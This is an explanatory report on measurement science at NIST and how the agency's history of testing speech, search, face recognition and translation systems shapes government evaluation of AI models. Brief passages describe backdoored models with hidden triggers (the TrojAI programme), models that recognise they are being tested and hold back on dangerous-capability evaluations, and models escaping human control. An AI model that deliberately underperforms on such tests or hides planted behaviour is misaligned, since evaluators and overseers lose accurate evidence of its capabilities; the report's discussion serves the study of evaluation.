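# How measurement science at standards agencies shapes government AI evaluation

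## What is measurement science, and what do standards agencies do?

Governments working on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly focused on testing. In November 2023, the United Kingdom and the United States each founded an AI safety institute, a state body whose staff evaluate advanced AI models by running structured tests of what the models can do or tend to do. By May 2024, ten countries and the European Union had agreed to link such institutes in a network, according to the Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. The United States placed its institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce laboratory founded in 1901 whose work includes maintaining the standard for the kilogram. The network's current name, which NIST uses in its news, is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation,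 and Science, a title that includes "measurement" but not "safety."

Governments had alternatives to testing. They could license AI developers, make them liable for harm, cap the computing power used in training, or fund research on making models safer, all while doing little testing. Perhaps testing came first in the United States because the job went to a measurement laboratory, and measuring is what such laboratories know how to do. Or perhaps officials wanted tests from the start and looked for people who could run them. Knowing what people at such a laboratory do helps in judging between these explanations, and a weight is the simplest example to start with.

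### Weighing a kilogram

Metrology, or measurement science, is the study of how to measure, including how to define the quantity being measured and how to state the uncertainty of a result. Suppose a company that makes laboratory scales owns a stainless-steel weight marked "1 kg" and wants to know its actual mass.

Before anyone touches a balance, someone has to say exactly which quantity is at stake. Metrologists call that quantity the measurand. Here it is mass, and mass is not quite what a balance responds to. Air buoys the weight up a little, as water does a swimmer, and it buoys up a bulky weight more than a compact one. So when a technician compares the company's weight X with a reference weight S, the mass of X comes out as

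m_X = m_S + Δ + ρ(V_X − V_S)

where m_S is the known mass of the reference, Δ is the difference on the balance, ρ is the density of the air, and V_X and V_S are the volumes of the two weights. The last term is not a nicety. A steel kilogram takes up about 125 cubic centimetres and a platinum-iridium one about 46.5, and a cubic centimetre of room air has a mass of about 1.2 milligrams, so the correction comes to roughly 94 milligrams. Say the balance repeats its own readings with a standard deviation of 0.04 milligrams. A technician who forgot about the air would be wrong by more than two thousand times that amount, and could go on weighing all week without noticing.

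Repeatability is how closely the results agree when the same person repeats the same measurement on the same equipment. Averaging the readings reduces the effect of scatter, but not of a mistake that is the same every time. The error from scatter shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so averaging sixteen weighings reduces an error of 0.04 milligrams to 0.01.

The formula also needs a value for m_S, which comes from calibration, the comparison of a weight or an instrument with a standard of known value. A result is traceable when an unbroken, documented series of calibrations links it to an agreed reference. For mass, that reference is the kilogram of the International System of Units, which scientists have defined since 2019 through the Planck constant, a fixed number from quantum physics. According to NIST's *Calibration of Mass Standards*, the international community sets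 a consensus value for the kilogram. NIST contributes measurements from its Kibble balance, a machine that weighs an object against an electromagnetic force. Its staff then transfer the consensus value to a pool of platinum-iridium and stainless-steel kilograms, which they use to calibrate customers' weights.

NIST's customer carries out the rest of the chain. As NIST describes it, the company sends its reference weight to NIST, and NIST returns it with a report of the result and its uncertainty. The company keeps careful records, uses the reference weight to calibrate its working standards, and uses those to calibrate the units it sells. After a suitable interval, the buyer sends the unit back and the company calibrates it again.

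*Metrological Traceability Frequently Asked Questions and NIST Policy* (Possolo, Bruce and Watters, 2021) describes traceability as a property of a measurement result, although people often call instruments or laboratories "traceable." Owning an instrument that NIST calibrated is not enough to make a result traceable. NIST vouches only for its own results. Whoever reports a result must document the measurement process and the chain of calibrations behind it, and whoever relies on the result must judge whether the claim of traceability holds up.

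Each value in the chain comes with a stated uncertainty. Suppose the technician assigns an uncertainty of 0.02 milligrams to the reference mass, 0.01 to the averaged readings and 0.02 to the air correction, all as standard deviations. If the three are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.03 milligrams. Laboratories usually multiply this by a coverage factor, often 2, which here gives a range of plus or minus 0.06 milligrams around the reported mass, called a coverage interval. The glossary of IAS (2022), an accreditor of laboratories, uses the international definition, which says that the interval contains the true value with a stated probability, given the information available. With a factor of 2, the probability is about 95%. Every calibration adds some uncertainty, so the scale at the bottom of the chain is always less certain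 than the kilogram at the top.

How small a measurement's uncertainty needs to be depends on its use. Zeina Kubarych, who leads the Mass and Force Group at NIST, says the group can measure a 30,000-pound object to within a tenth of a pound, or around three parts in a million. That is excellent for the nuclear waste containers her team was working on, but an uncertainty of a tenth of a pound, about 45 grams, would be useless to a pharmacist. More generally, under NIST's policy as Possolo and colleagues describe it, a traceable result can still be unfit for its purpose.

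### Concepts without a reference mass

None of this equipment tests whether mass was the right thing to measure. Mass doesn't need that check, because physics describes precisely what mass does, and instruments that work on different principles give matching results. Psychologists had neither advantage when they tried to measure intelligence or anxiety, so they developed a check called construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. A "construct" is a concept that nobody can observe directly and that researchers have to infer from behaviour. The American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave construct validity its classic statement in 1955.

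Researchers build a case for a test's construct validity by predicting what should be true if the test measures the intended concept, then checking those predictions. No single number summarizes the result. Scores on an anxiety test, for example, should agree with other measures of anxiety but not track reading speed or vocabulary. They should also help predict who avoids crowded rooms, and they should fall after a treatment that works. A failed prediction counts against the test or the theory of anxiety behind it, and it can be hard to tell which.

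Most of what governments want to know about AI systems is of this second kind. Suppose officials ask whether a model would help an untrained person to make a chemical weapon. Testers give the model 500 multiple-choice questions on chemistry and it gets 80% of them right. If the questions are a random draw from a larger pool, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so the testers can report 80%, give or take 3.6 points. That interval is valid, but it covers only the error from sampling the questions. It doesn't show how well the score predicts the model's ability to guide a beginner through laboratory work. The questions might have been in the model's training data. A model could also do badly on the questions and still give excellent practical advice. As with the forgotten air, asking another 5,000 questions of the same type would narrow the interval without reducing the error.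 Testers call the extra ability that people gain from a model "uplift", and NIST is still working out how to measure it. In November 2026 it opened a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment.

Metrologists have begun to move beyond quantities, though not very far. The committee that maintains the field's international vocabulary, JCGM (2023), gave a chapter of its draft revision to "nominal properties", such as blood group, which classify a thing without placing it on a scale. The previous edition had an entry on the subject. Unlike blood group, trustworthiness and safety are not well understood and have no agreed test, and no laboratory has a reference specimen of either.

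### Standards, tests and rules

The word "standard" can mean a physical reference, such as a metal weight, or a document, and NIST works with both. Testing, checking and law-making involve both kinds of standard, and the differences among all of these affect what NIST can do about AI.

| Activity | What it is | Example: a shop scale | NIST's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement standards | Objects, materials or instruments with a known value, for comparison | A reference kilogram | Maintains them, calibrates customers' weights against them, supplies reference materials |
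| Documentary standards | Written, agreed specifications or procedures | The text that sets how far a scale may err | Contributes research and drafts, coordinates, publishes guidance |
| Test methods | Step-by-step procedures for producing a result | Which weights go on the pan, where and how often | Develops and publishes them |
| Conformity assessment | Checking a product or service against a specification | An inspector tries the scale and passes or fails it | Accredits some of the laboratories that do the checking |
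| Regulation | Binding rules with penalties | State law against trading on a bad scale | None |

In the United States, NIST and the states share the work of keeping grocery scales accurate. A national conference of weights-and-measures officials votes on the text of a handbook of tolerances for scales, NIST publishes it, and states adopt it into law. A state or county inspector then checks the grocer's scale with test weights traceable to NIST. If the scale is off, the state punishes the grocer, since NIST is involved in nearly every step but has no power to fine anyone.

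Conformity assessment is the least clear-cut entry in the table. NIST runs the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program, which recognises testing and calibration laboratories as competent in particular tasks. In this role, NIST checks the laboratories that do the checking. Possolo and colleagues note that accreditation does not in itself entitle a laboratory to approve any product.

NIST does measurement but clearly does not regulate. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, draws a contrast with car safety. Researchers at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash vehicles with dummies inside, analyse the data and share it with the public, and the same agency prescribes national safety standards. NIST's documents can still become binding, but that decision belongs to legislators, regulators or buyers. States have made them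 binding for scales, for example, and federal law makes some of NIST's computer-security standards compulsory for government agencies.

### From the Bureau of Standards to the AI centre

Congress created the agency in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. The bureau kept the country's measurement standards and tested products for other parts of the government. In 1953, its director nearly lost his job over one of those tests.

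The historian Joseph Martin (2025) tells the story in *Physics Today*. Bureau scientists had been testing additives for car batteries since the early 1920s and had found them worthless. In the late 1940s a California entrepreneur, Jess Ritchie, began to sell one called AD-X2, a mix of magnesium sulfate and sodium sulfate, and insisted it was different. The bureau tested it repeatedly, once with Ritchie, and found no effect. In February 1953 the Post Office responded to those results with a fraud order that barred Ritchie's company from doing business by mail. The new secretary of commerce, Sinclair Weeks, had chaired the board of a company that used AD-X2 and was satisfied with it. Weeks got the order suspended, and in late March one of his assistant secretaries asked the bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign. Weeks complained that the bureau had not been objective enough because it ignored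 "the play of the market place".

Scientific societies protested, and scores of the bureau's technical staff threatened to quit. Within weeks the secretary agreed to let Astin stay while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the tests. Astin also had to defend them before a Senate committee, and the hearings went rather badly. Several senators could not believe that so many experienced mechanics were wrong, and wanted trials on working vehicles. Astin replied that a laboratory test was more practical because it allowed much better control, while a road trial would add variables. The bureau's scientists plausibly attributed customers' satisfaction to the instructions, which told users to clean the terminals, top up the fluid and charge the battery slowly. Those steps help a tired battery with or without the powder. Still, the senators had a reasonable concern. The laboratory tests were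 far shorter than the life of a battery, and precise voltage readings could not establish the tests' validity, that is, whether they captured what a fleet owner means by a battery that lasts.

The academy's committee sided with the bureau, calling its tests "excellent" and the material "without merit", according to Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953). Astin kept his job until 1969. But the Post Office dropped the fraud order for good, saying that it could not prove intent to deceive and that the Senate committee considered the product's effectiveness an open question. The bureau had successfully defended its independence, but Ritchie went on selling AD-X2. NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a later official history, pairs the affair with another dispute over product testing and identifies a common element: the results had appeared in a form open to the general public.

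The affair still matters inside the agency. Martin describes Astin as a symbol at NIST to this day, and the agency promotes a film about the episode, which its writer and director discusses in NIST's *Standing Up for Scientific Integrity*. These are better evidence of how people at NIST like to see the agency than of how they behave under pressure. Astin told a meeting of physicists that May that the bureau's staff already believed in objectivity and open communication, so the affair did not create the ideal. It probably did strengthen a particular form of neutrality, in which the bureau reports what its instruments show and leaves the rest to others. When senators asked why customers kept buying a useless product, Astin answered that this would take market research, which was not the bureau's business.

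In 1988 Congress renamed the bureau the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and widened its mission to include the competitiveness of American industry. Staff had already begun testing early AI systems by then. The Department of Commerce's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* still describes NIST as one of the nation's oldest physical science laboratories, and gives its purpose as promoting innovation and competitiveness through measurement science, standards and technology. A 1995 law told federal agencies to use standards from voluntary, consensus-based bodies where practical, and made NIST the coordinator. In AI, too, NIST's charge covers voluntary standards, guidelines, best practices and frameworks for managing risk, according to Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

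NIST's AI centre began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since an executive order of September 29, 2026.

That order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Wiley explains that the new term covers whatever federal law already defines as AI, and that existing statutes, regulations and contracts stay as they are. The term therefore includes simple tools such as spam filters. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days to draft a proper definition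 for Congress. SI already had a meaning at NIST, because in metrology it stands for the International System of Units, which includes the kilogram.

The centre's duties, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, resemble those of the old bureau. Staff develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards. They sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. They also assess foreign AI systems and represent American interests abroad, including by opposing foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome. None of these duties gives staff the power to block or recall a model.

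## What AI testing did NIST do before AI safety?

NIST had been testing AI systems for more than fifty years when the AI Safety Institute opened there in late 2023. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), a draft that staff circulated before a workshop, the work began in the late 1960s with automatic fingerprint identification systems. Such a system either finds the right person or doesn't, so the agency could count its mistakes. Over the following decades, NIST mostly measured this kind of accuracy, along with robustness, which is how well accuracy holds up when the data are noisy or unfamiliar.

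Tests of speech and language software came later, in the 1980s. They matter more to this report because they gave NIST a routine that its staff then used for almost everything else.

### A task, a hidden test and one score

The routine grew out of a funding problem. In 1966 a committee under John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, persuaded the US government to stop paying for research on machine translation. Three years later Pierce attacked speech recognition in a letter to an acoustics journal. He wrote that people in the field built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, and that nobody gained any sure knowledge. "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," he wrote. Over the next decade most American researchers kept to very limited speech problems or stayed out of the field.

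Liberman, in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the man who led IBM's speech research, describes how the field recovered. Jelinek's group compared algorithms on fixed sets of recordings, using a score that a computer worked out. In 1986 Charles Wayne was starting a speech programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder. Wayne took up the idea and made research groups compete as well as algorithms. In its mature form, the common task method goes like this:

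1. A funder sets a task, such as transcribing sentences that people read aloud.
2. NIST prepares the data, gives the teams one part to develop their systems on, and withholds the rest.
3. NIST releases the test recordings without the answers, and the teams run their systems and send back the output.
4. NIST scores every team's output with the same metric and the same software.
5. The teams meet at a workshop, compare scores and explain what they did, and the organisers adjust the next round.

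For speech, the metric is word error rate. A person types out what the speaker actually said, which gives a reference transcript of N words. Software lines up the system's output with the reference and counts substitutions (S), where the system wrote a wrong word, deletions (D), where it missed one, and insertions (I), where it added one. Then

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

A system that makes 5 substitutions, 3 deletions and 2 insertions against 100 reference words has an error rate of 10/100, or 10%. It got 92 of the 100 words right, because insertions don't replace or remove any reference words. So "92% correct" and "10% error" both describe this output, and a team that wanted to look good would quote the first. A system that adds many words can have an error rate above 100%.

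There can also be more than one way to line up the system's words with the speaker's. Suppose the speaker says "ships in port today" and the system writes "ships import today". The system could have replaced "in" with "import" and dropped "port", which makes two errors, or dropped both words and inserted "import", which makes three. The software uses the alignment with the lowest total penalty, so it counts two errors in four spoken words, a word error rate of 50%.

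According to Liberman, DARPA's main motive at first was to persuade sceptics that the new programme would avoid the "glamour" and "deceit" that Pierce had complained about. Researchers grumbled that the frequent tests were like going back to kindergarten. The method lasted anyway, partly because it gave newcomers a well-defined problem and the data to work on it. It also gave programme managers a record of small, steady gains to show whoever controlled the budget during the decades before there was much of a product.

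The bureau's role in AI evaluation grew largely because a funder needed a neutral scorer, but it also built on the staff's earlier work. David Pallett, who ran the speech tests, had published a procedure for assessing speech recognisers in the bureau's journal in 1985, and he modelled the DARPA tests on it.

### Speech: learning to test by getting it wrong

The first round, in March 1987, was fairly rough. Texas Instruments had recorded people reading sentences about naval operations, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. The organisers planned to use 1,200 test sentences for each of two types of system but cut this to 100, partly because processing took so long (Pallett, 1987, *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*). Carnegie Mellon University tested a system meant to recognise any speaker's words, using ten sentences from each of ten speakers. The company BBN tested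 one trained on particular voices, using 25 sentences from each of four speakers.

Carnegie Mellon's hundred sentences contained 836 words. If every word were an independent trial, an error rate of 10% would have a standard error of about one percentage point. The words were not independent, because a system that does poorly with one speaker's accent will do poorly on all ten of that speaker's sentences. The real uncertainty was therefore larger, and a two-point gap between systems would have been very weak evidence that one was better.

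Each team also scored itself with its own software. Carnegie Mellon's system sometimes produced "CITRUS-1", its internal label for one pronunciation of "citrus", and BBN's system wrote "San Diego" as two words where the reference had one. Until the teams agreed on whether to count such differences as errors, two teams that both reported a 10% error rate had not measured the same quantity. Settling this was ordinary standards work, similar to setting the rules for grocery scales. The bureau collected the teams' scoring programs, combined what seemed to be their best features into its own program, and distributed it for the October round.

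Pallett (1988), in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, was frank about what else had gone wrong:

- For October 1987 the bureau reused some sentences that BBN's system had failed on in March, hoping to show progress. Nobody finished that analysis, and the hard sentences biased the overall scores downwards.
- The "random" test sentences were typically the first 25 on each speaker's tape. People tend to read more carefully at the start of a session.
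- Eight of the twelve speakers in the June 1988 test also appeared in material that teams might have trained on. Researchers agreed on a standard training set of 72 speakers that left them out.

Testers of today's language models call that last problem contamination. Pallett had already seen another version in 1987. He let teams rerun the test sentences to compare different settings, but conceded that doing this extensively "constitutes training on test material".

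The scoring software also had its own error. Another researcher, Hunt, simulated outputs with known mistakes and checked what the alignment method reported. For a good system, the method was almost exact, reporting an insertion rate of 2.46% when the true rate was 2.54%. For a very bad one, with a true insertion rate of 100% and a deletion rate of 26.9%, it reported 73.2% and 0.16%, which gives a total word error rate of about 154% instead of 181%. Hunt thought the share of words correctly recognised was a more reliable measure. The field kept using word error rate, which does little harm when systems are good. Hunt's check is what a metrologist would do with any instrument, and it came strikingly early in this field.

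The bureau also tried a more realistic test. In March 1987, three people visited both laboratories and read 30 sentences each into a microphone. The systems processed three to five sentences in half an hour. Error rates for these visitors were about the same as for the recorded speakers, but higher than for some of the practised speakers whom laboratories used in demonstrations. Funders had been judging systems by those demonstrations. The visits took considerable effort, so the organisers dropped them for June 1988 and used only the recordings.

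The programme grew quickly after that. Pallett (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)*, lists SRI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory among the early participants and expects AT&T Bell Laboratories to join. By the late 1990s NIST was testing systems on broadcast news, which is far harder to transcribe than sentences about ships read aloud. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1998), in *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results*, report that the best word error rate fell by one sixth in a year, from 16.2% to 13.5%, a gain that a demonstration would not have revealed.

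### Search: letting the contestants help build the test

Testing a speech recognition system requires a transcript, which a person can type. Testing a search engine is harder because the tester needs to know every document in the collection that a good search should find.

In the 1960s the librarian Cyril Cleverdon built the small "Cranfield" collection, which had 1,400 aerospace engineering abstracts and 200 queries, according to Soboroff's *Shared Data and Community Evaluations*. Other groups built their own collections over the next two decades, but none went much beyond 10,000 documents. In 1991 DARPA asked NIST for a far larger one. NIST staff have given its planned size as half a million documents in one account and about a million in another. The collection released in 1993 held 1,077,909 documents, according to Language Log's *TREC* (2025), and the people who assembled it had to get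 much of the text off truckloads of old magnetic tape.

At 30 seconds per document, judging a million documents for a single query would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. To reduce this work, NIST uses a method called pooling, which it first used at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) in 1992. Every team runs its search engine on the same queries and submits a ranked list of results for each. NIST combines the top results from each list, removes duplicates and has people judge only those documents. It counts all other documents as irrelevant.

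Suppose three engines answer one query, and NIST pools the top three results from each. Engine A returns documents 1, 4 and 7, engine B returns 4, 2 and 9, and engine C returns 1, 4 and 8. The pool has six distinct documents, so the assessor reads six instead of a million. If the assessor finds 1, 4 and 9 relevant, engine A has a precision of 2/3, because two of its three results were relevant, and a recall of 2/3, because it found two of the three known relevant documents.

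Suppose a fourth engine arrives a year later and works in a completely different way. It returns document 12, which is perfect, but gets no credit because no earlier engine ranked that document highly, so no assessor ever read it. Pooling only works if the engines that feed the pool are varied enough to find nearly everything relevant between them. Soboroff, Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Multimedia and Language Tasks*, give this as a reason NIST asked DARPA to open the test to teams from all over the world. DARPA agreed, and 28 groups came to the first conference.

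TREC's method is quite strange by the standards of a metrology laboratory, because the competing search engines' own output determines which documents get judged, and the final reference is an assessor's opinion about relevance. The method is better suited to comparing engines than to measuring what share of the relevant documents any one engine finds. TREC's founder, Donna Harman, wanted such comparisons. She complained that search researchers had run experiments for thirty years without a concerted effort to use the same data and evaluation techniques, so their results didn't build on one another.

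By most accounts TREC did what she hoped. NIST credits participants with doubling the number of useful documents that a search returns, and says that most commercial search engines use techniques that first appeared at TREC. NIST is describing its own program, but outsiders have praised it too. The National Academies' independent review, *An Assessment of Selected Divisions of the Information Technology Laboratory* (2021), rated the group behind TREC as the best in the world at what it does.

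A good TREC score is necessary but not sufficient for helping real users. *On Evaluating Language Technologies*, a Microsoft talk on NIST's evaluations, describes a test collection as a calibrated abstraction of a search task.

### Faces: running the software in-house

In the face recognition tests, NIST kept much more control. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* explains that developers send in the algorithm itself rather than its answers, as compiled software that fits an interface NIST specifies, and that NIST runs it on images it holds. NIST can't see how the algorithm works. Because developers can't see the test photos, they can't tune the software to them or quietly fix a bad answer by hand.

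*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) tested how well software could take a new photo of someone and find that person in a database. Its main dataset had 26.6 million photos of 12.3 million people. The software can fail to return a person who is in the database (a miss), or return somebody else when the person isn't there (a false match). Setting a stricter threshold for what counts as a match reduces false matches but increases misses, so an error rate should be reported with the threshold used. The threshold can be zero if a detective will look through the list of candidates, but not if an automatic gate acts on the result.

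NIST tested 127 algorithms from 39 developers and found that face search had become 20 times better between 2014 and 2018. The best algorithm failed on 0.2% of searches with good photos, compared with 4% for the best one five years earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition 20 times more accurate with advances in convolutional neural networks*. NIST attributed the gain to convolutional neural networks, which had become the dominant technique in academic image recognition a few years before, so its test measured the improvement well but probably didn't cause it.

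In December 2019 the same three researchers published a study of how errors vary between groups of people, which an overall error rate doesn't show. For one-to-one matching, where software decides whether two photos show the same person, they found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data strongly affects the gap.

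The study is the best evidence that NIST's older methods could address questions of harm as well as performance. The researchers took an error they already knew how to count and counted it separately for each group, which required no new theory of fairness. The findings drew attention outside the laboratory, and the National Academies' reviewers counted about 160 presentations of them, including testimony to Congress and a segment on *60 Minutes*. The reviewers also noted that other researchers had found similar gaps in speech and language software, and that NIST's division had not yet addressed those gaps.

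### Translation, and tests with soldiers

A sentence can have many good translations, which gave NIST a problem in testing machine translation that it didn't have with faces and speech. For DARPA's GALE programme, which ran from 2006 to 2011, NIST counted the edits needed to make a machine's output fluent and accurate. A 20-word translation that needs three changes, for example, scores 3/20, or 15%. This method allows for different good wordings, but skilled people had to be paid to do the editing. NIST later ran a project called MetricsMaTr to find automatic measures that are useful for judging translation quality. NIST's *Past Projects* lists both, along with more than a dozen other programmes that have ended.

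Another project, TRANSTAC, involved speech translators for soldiers and marines. NIST tested the speech recognition, translation and voice components separately, then tested the whole device. In one trial, a US Marine and a Pashto speaker held a conversation through a smartphone. NIST's *Researchers Share Useful Lessons Learned in Evaluating Emerging Technologies*, which describes this kind of work, opens with a joke that any sufficiently advanced technology is "indistinguishable from a rigged demo".

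### How the field came to test the same way

Almost anyone who has taken a machine learning course has used NIST's data, often without knowing it. NIST collected handwritten characters from Census Bureau employees and high-school students, and offered the employees' writing for training and the students' for testing. In the 1990s, Yann LeCun and colleagues mixed the two groups so that the training and test sets each contained both kinds of writer. They named the result MNIST, for "Modified NIST", and for years it was the standard first test of a new method. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) notes that the best systems now read about 99.87% of the digits correctly, so MNIST no longer separates good methods from bad ones.

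LeCun's remix changed what the test measures, though it may also have corrected a mistake, as people sometimes say. Under NIST's split, a system was trained on digits written by office workers and tested on digits written by teenagers, which is closer to what happens when someone sells a product. Under LeCun's, the training and test digits come from the same mix of writers. This fits one of the conditions that Freiesleben and Zezulka set for reading a benchmark score as an estimate of future error, which is that the test cases must be independent draws from the population the claim is about. The resulting score is easier to interpret but applies to fewer situations.

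Historians of the field generally trace this way of working to DARPA's speech programme. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) dates benchmarking to the common task method of the 1980s. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) follows it through TREC and NIST's translation tests to modern machine learning. *More than Marketing?* (2024) adds that once teams had the data and the scoring software, they no longer had to wait for the official test and could change something, score it and change it again in an afternoon.

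The method also had roots outside NIST. Bill Highleyman described much of it in a 1959 thesis on handwriting recognition and mailed his data to other researchers. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives much credit to David Aha, who as a graduate student put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. That collection owed little to NIST. Machine learning benchmarks still closely resemble NIST's tests, and the main difference is that machine learning researchers often left out the neutral party. Many popular benchmarks publish their questions and answers, and developers often report their own scores.

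Researchers disagree about whether this focus on measurement helped the field. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites Koch and Peterson's argument that chasing scores produced a monoculture, because the safest way to publish was to improve a proven method slightly. Some of the language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) blamed DARPA's demand for metrics after 2001 for depriving riskier ideas, including neural networks, of funding. Others said measurement finally made the field abandon theories that people liked for their elegance but that didn't work. The two groups can both be right, since neural networks lacked funding while they scored badly and became dominant after they won an image recognition contest.

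This shared history makes it harder to say what AI safety inherited from NIST in particular. If a government with no measurement laboratory had hired a few machine learning researchers in 2023 to look into dangerous AI, the researchers would probably still have picked some tasks, held back the answers and compared scores, because that's how they learned to find out whether something works.

### Does the record carry over to general models?

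By 2021 NIST was trying to turn its separate programmes into something more general. It held a workshop on AI measurement and evaluation from June 15 to 17 that year. In a draft circulated beforehand, NIST put its record at "hundreds of evaluations of thousands of AI systems", wording that its *SI measurement and evaluation* still uses almost unchanged. Staff also wrote that they didn't believe any single metric could cover all of AI, and that they couldn't address every application one by one. The draft has only a short paragraph on safety, mostly about the word's many meanings.

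The main idea for trustworthiness was a conference called TRUC, with shared data, shared metrics and a closing workshop. Its format and name came more or less directly from TREC. NIST's staff seem to have used the format they knew for a new and much vaguer question. However, that format had worked for thirty years, and the people who suggested TRUC did so at an outside workshop, at the National Academies.

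TrojAI, a programme for an intelligence research agency, was the closest of NIST's projects to AI safety. An attacker who tampers with a model's training can plant a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Teams built detectors for such models, and NIST ran the detectors on models it withheld from the teams. The question was new, but NIST used a familiar design in which it prepared the test models and so knew which ones had the hidden behaviour.

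People who doubt that this experience transfers to AI safety usually start with the fact that the earlier tests had known answers. The label on a photo in a face test establishes who is in it, but nothing comparable establishes whether a chatbot's advice would help someone make a weapon, or how persuasive it is. The government also held millions of labelled photos, an advantage it doesn't have with text. Universities and companies had long since overtaken NIST on general language tests. Sceptics add that a language model can learn to pass a fixed, published procedure, which is the kind standards agencies like to produce.

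Even the narrow tests had trouble outside the laboratory. Aksënova and Flynn (2021), in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?*, point to speech systems with impressive benchmark results that struggle when people use them for something else. If a word error rate doesn't travel well from one kind of speech to another, it's hard to be optimistic about scores that are supposed to cover everything a general model might do. (Validity problems in current benchmarks come up in a later section.)

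The critics' point about known answers fits the face tests well but TREC poorly, because TREC's reference was always a person's judgement. NIST's *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC)*, a set of slides for the 2021 workshop, lists tasks that resemble chatbot tests. In one, which began in 2019, systems answered a series of connected questions, as a digital assistant would. In another, systems were penalised more for wrong or deceptive answers about health than for irrelevant ones. Soboroff and colleagues also argue that researchers should help to design the tests they take, so that the tests improve along with the technology. On that view, NIST's contribution to a new problem is its experience of running this cycle, which it has continued with a new AI evaluation programme in 2026.

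The National Academies' reviewers admired the division's statistical rigour and thought its face and fingerprint evaluations among the best in the world, but they could find no specific objectives against which it measured its own success. They called the evaluation of systems that work interactively with people an open problem to which NIST could contribute. Staff were already turning down requests, and industry paid far more for the same skills. A large share of the division's money came from other agencies, which made it risky to hire permanent employees. NIST had few people to spare for the new job, though none of this shows that it couldn't do it.

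Some of the differences between the old tests and the new ones are easier to see side by side.

| | Speech tests | TREC | Face tests | Testing a general model for dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the testers get | Transcripts | Ranked lists of documents | Compiled software | Access to the model, often on the developer's computers |
| Where the right answer comes from | A typed transcript | An assessor's judgement | The person's known identity | Often expert judgement, sometimes a trial with people |
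| What the score is for | Comparing methods | Comparing methods | Comparing products | Deciding whether a model is dangerous |
| What a participant wants | A good score | A good score | A good score | Often, a finding of no danger |

The last row seems the most serious to both measurement people and safety people, and NIST's record helps least with it. In every programme NIST ran before 2023, the teams were trying as hard as they could. If a speech system got 10% of the words wrong, that was about the best its builders could manage that year, so the score was a decent estimate of what the system could do. In tests for dangerous abilities, a low score is good news for the developer, and some models can tell when they are being tested. The score might be low because the model can't do the task, because the testers asked badly or had too little time, or because the model held back.

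## Why did the United States give AI safety to a measurement agency?

In November 2023 the United States gave AI safety testing to NIST, although the agency's experience was a poor fit for tests in which the developer hopes for a low score. The choice grew out of several earlier decisions. Between 2019 and 2023, Congress and two presidents gave NIST a series of AI assignments, most of them about technical standards and public trust. By the time the assignments included safety, meaning the risk that a model helps someone make a weapon or escapes human control, the government usually gave AI work to NIST.

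### From benchmarks to dangerous capabilities

The story starts in 2016 with the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, which praised NIST's work but gave the agency no orders. The plan came from NITRD, the programme through which federal agencies coordinate their computing research. The sixth of its seven strategies is to measure and evaluate AI through standards and benchmarks. Most of the examples under that strategy are NIST's work: test methods for rescue robots, the TREC search conference and the face recognition tests. After describing the last two, the plan adds that "similar efforts are needed in other areas of AI".

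Long-term AI safety is in a different part of the plan, under strategy 4. There the planners asked for research on software that rewrites itself, including ways to check that it still follows its designers' goals, to confine it during evaluation, and to have it infer what its users value. The passage names no agency for this work. Strategy 6 lists safety among ten subjects that need standards, but safety there means risk management and hazard analysis. So the planners treated measuring AI and keeping it under control as separate problems, and they associated NIST with the first. The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) reaffirmed the existing strategies and added one on international collaboration.

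President Trump gave NIST its first direct instruction on AI in February 2019. Section 6(d) of *Executive Order 13859* (2019) set a 180-day deadline for the agency to write a plan for federal involvement in technical standards that support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems that use AI technologies". NIST had coordinated federal work on standards since the 1990s, but the presidential deadline and the emphasis on trustworthiness were new. The instruction appears in a section about regulating AI, just after one that told the budget office to look for ways to reduce barriers to AI's use. This placement makes standards look partly like a substitute for heavier rules.

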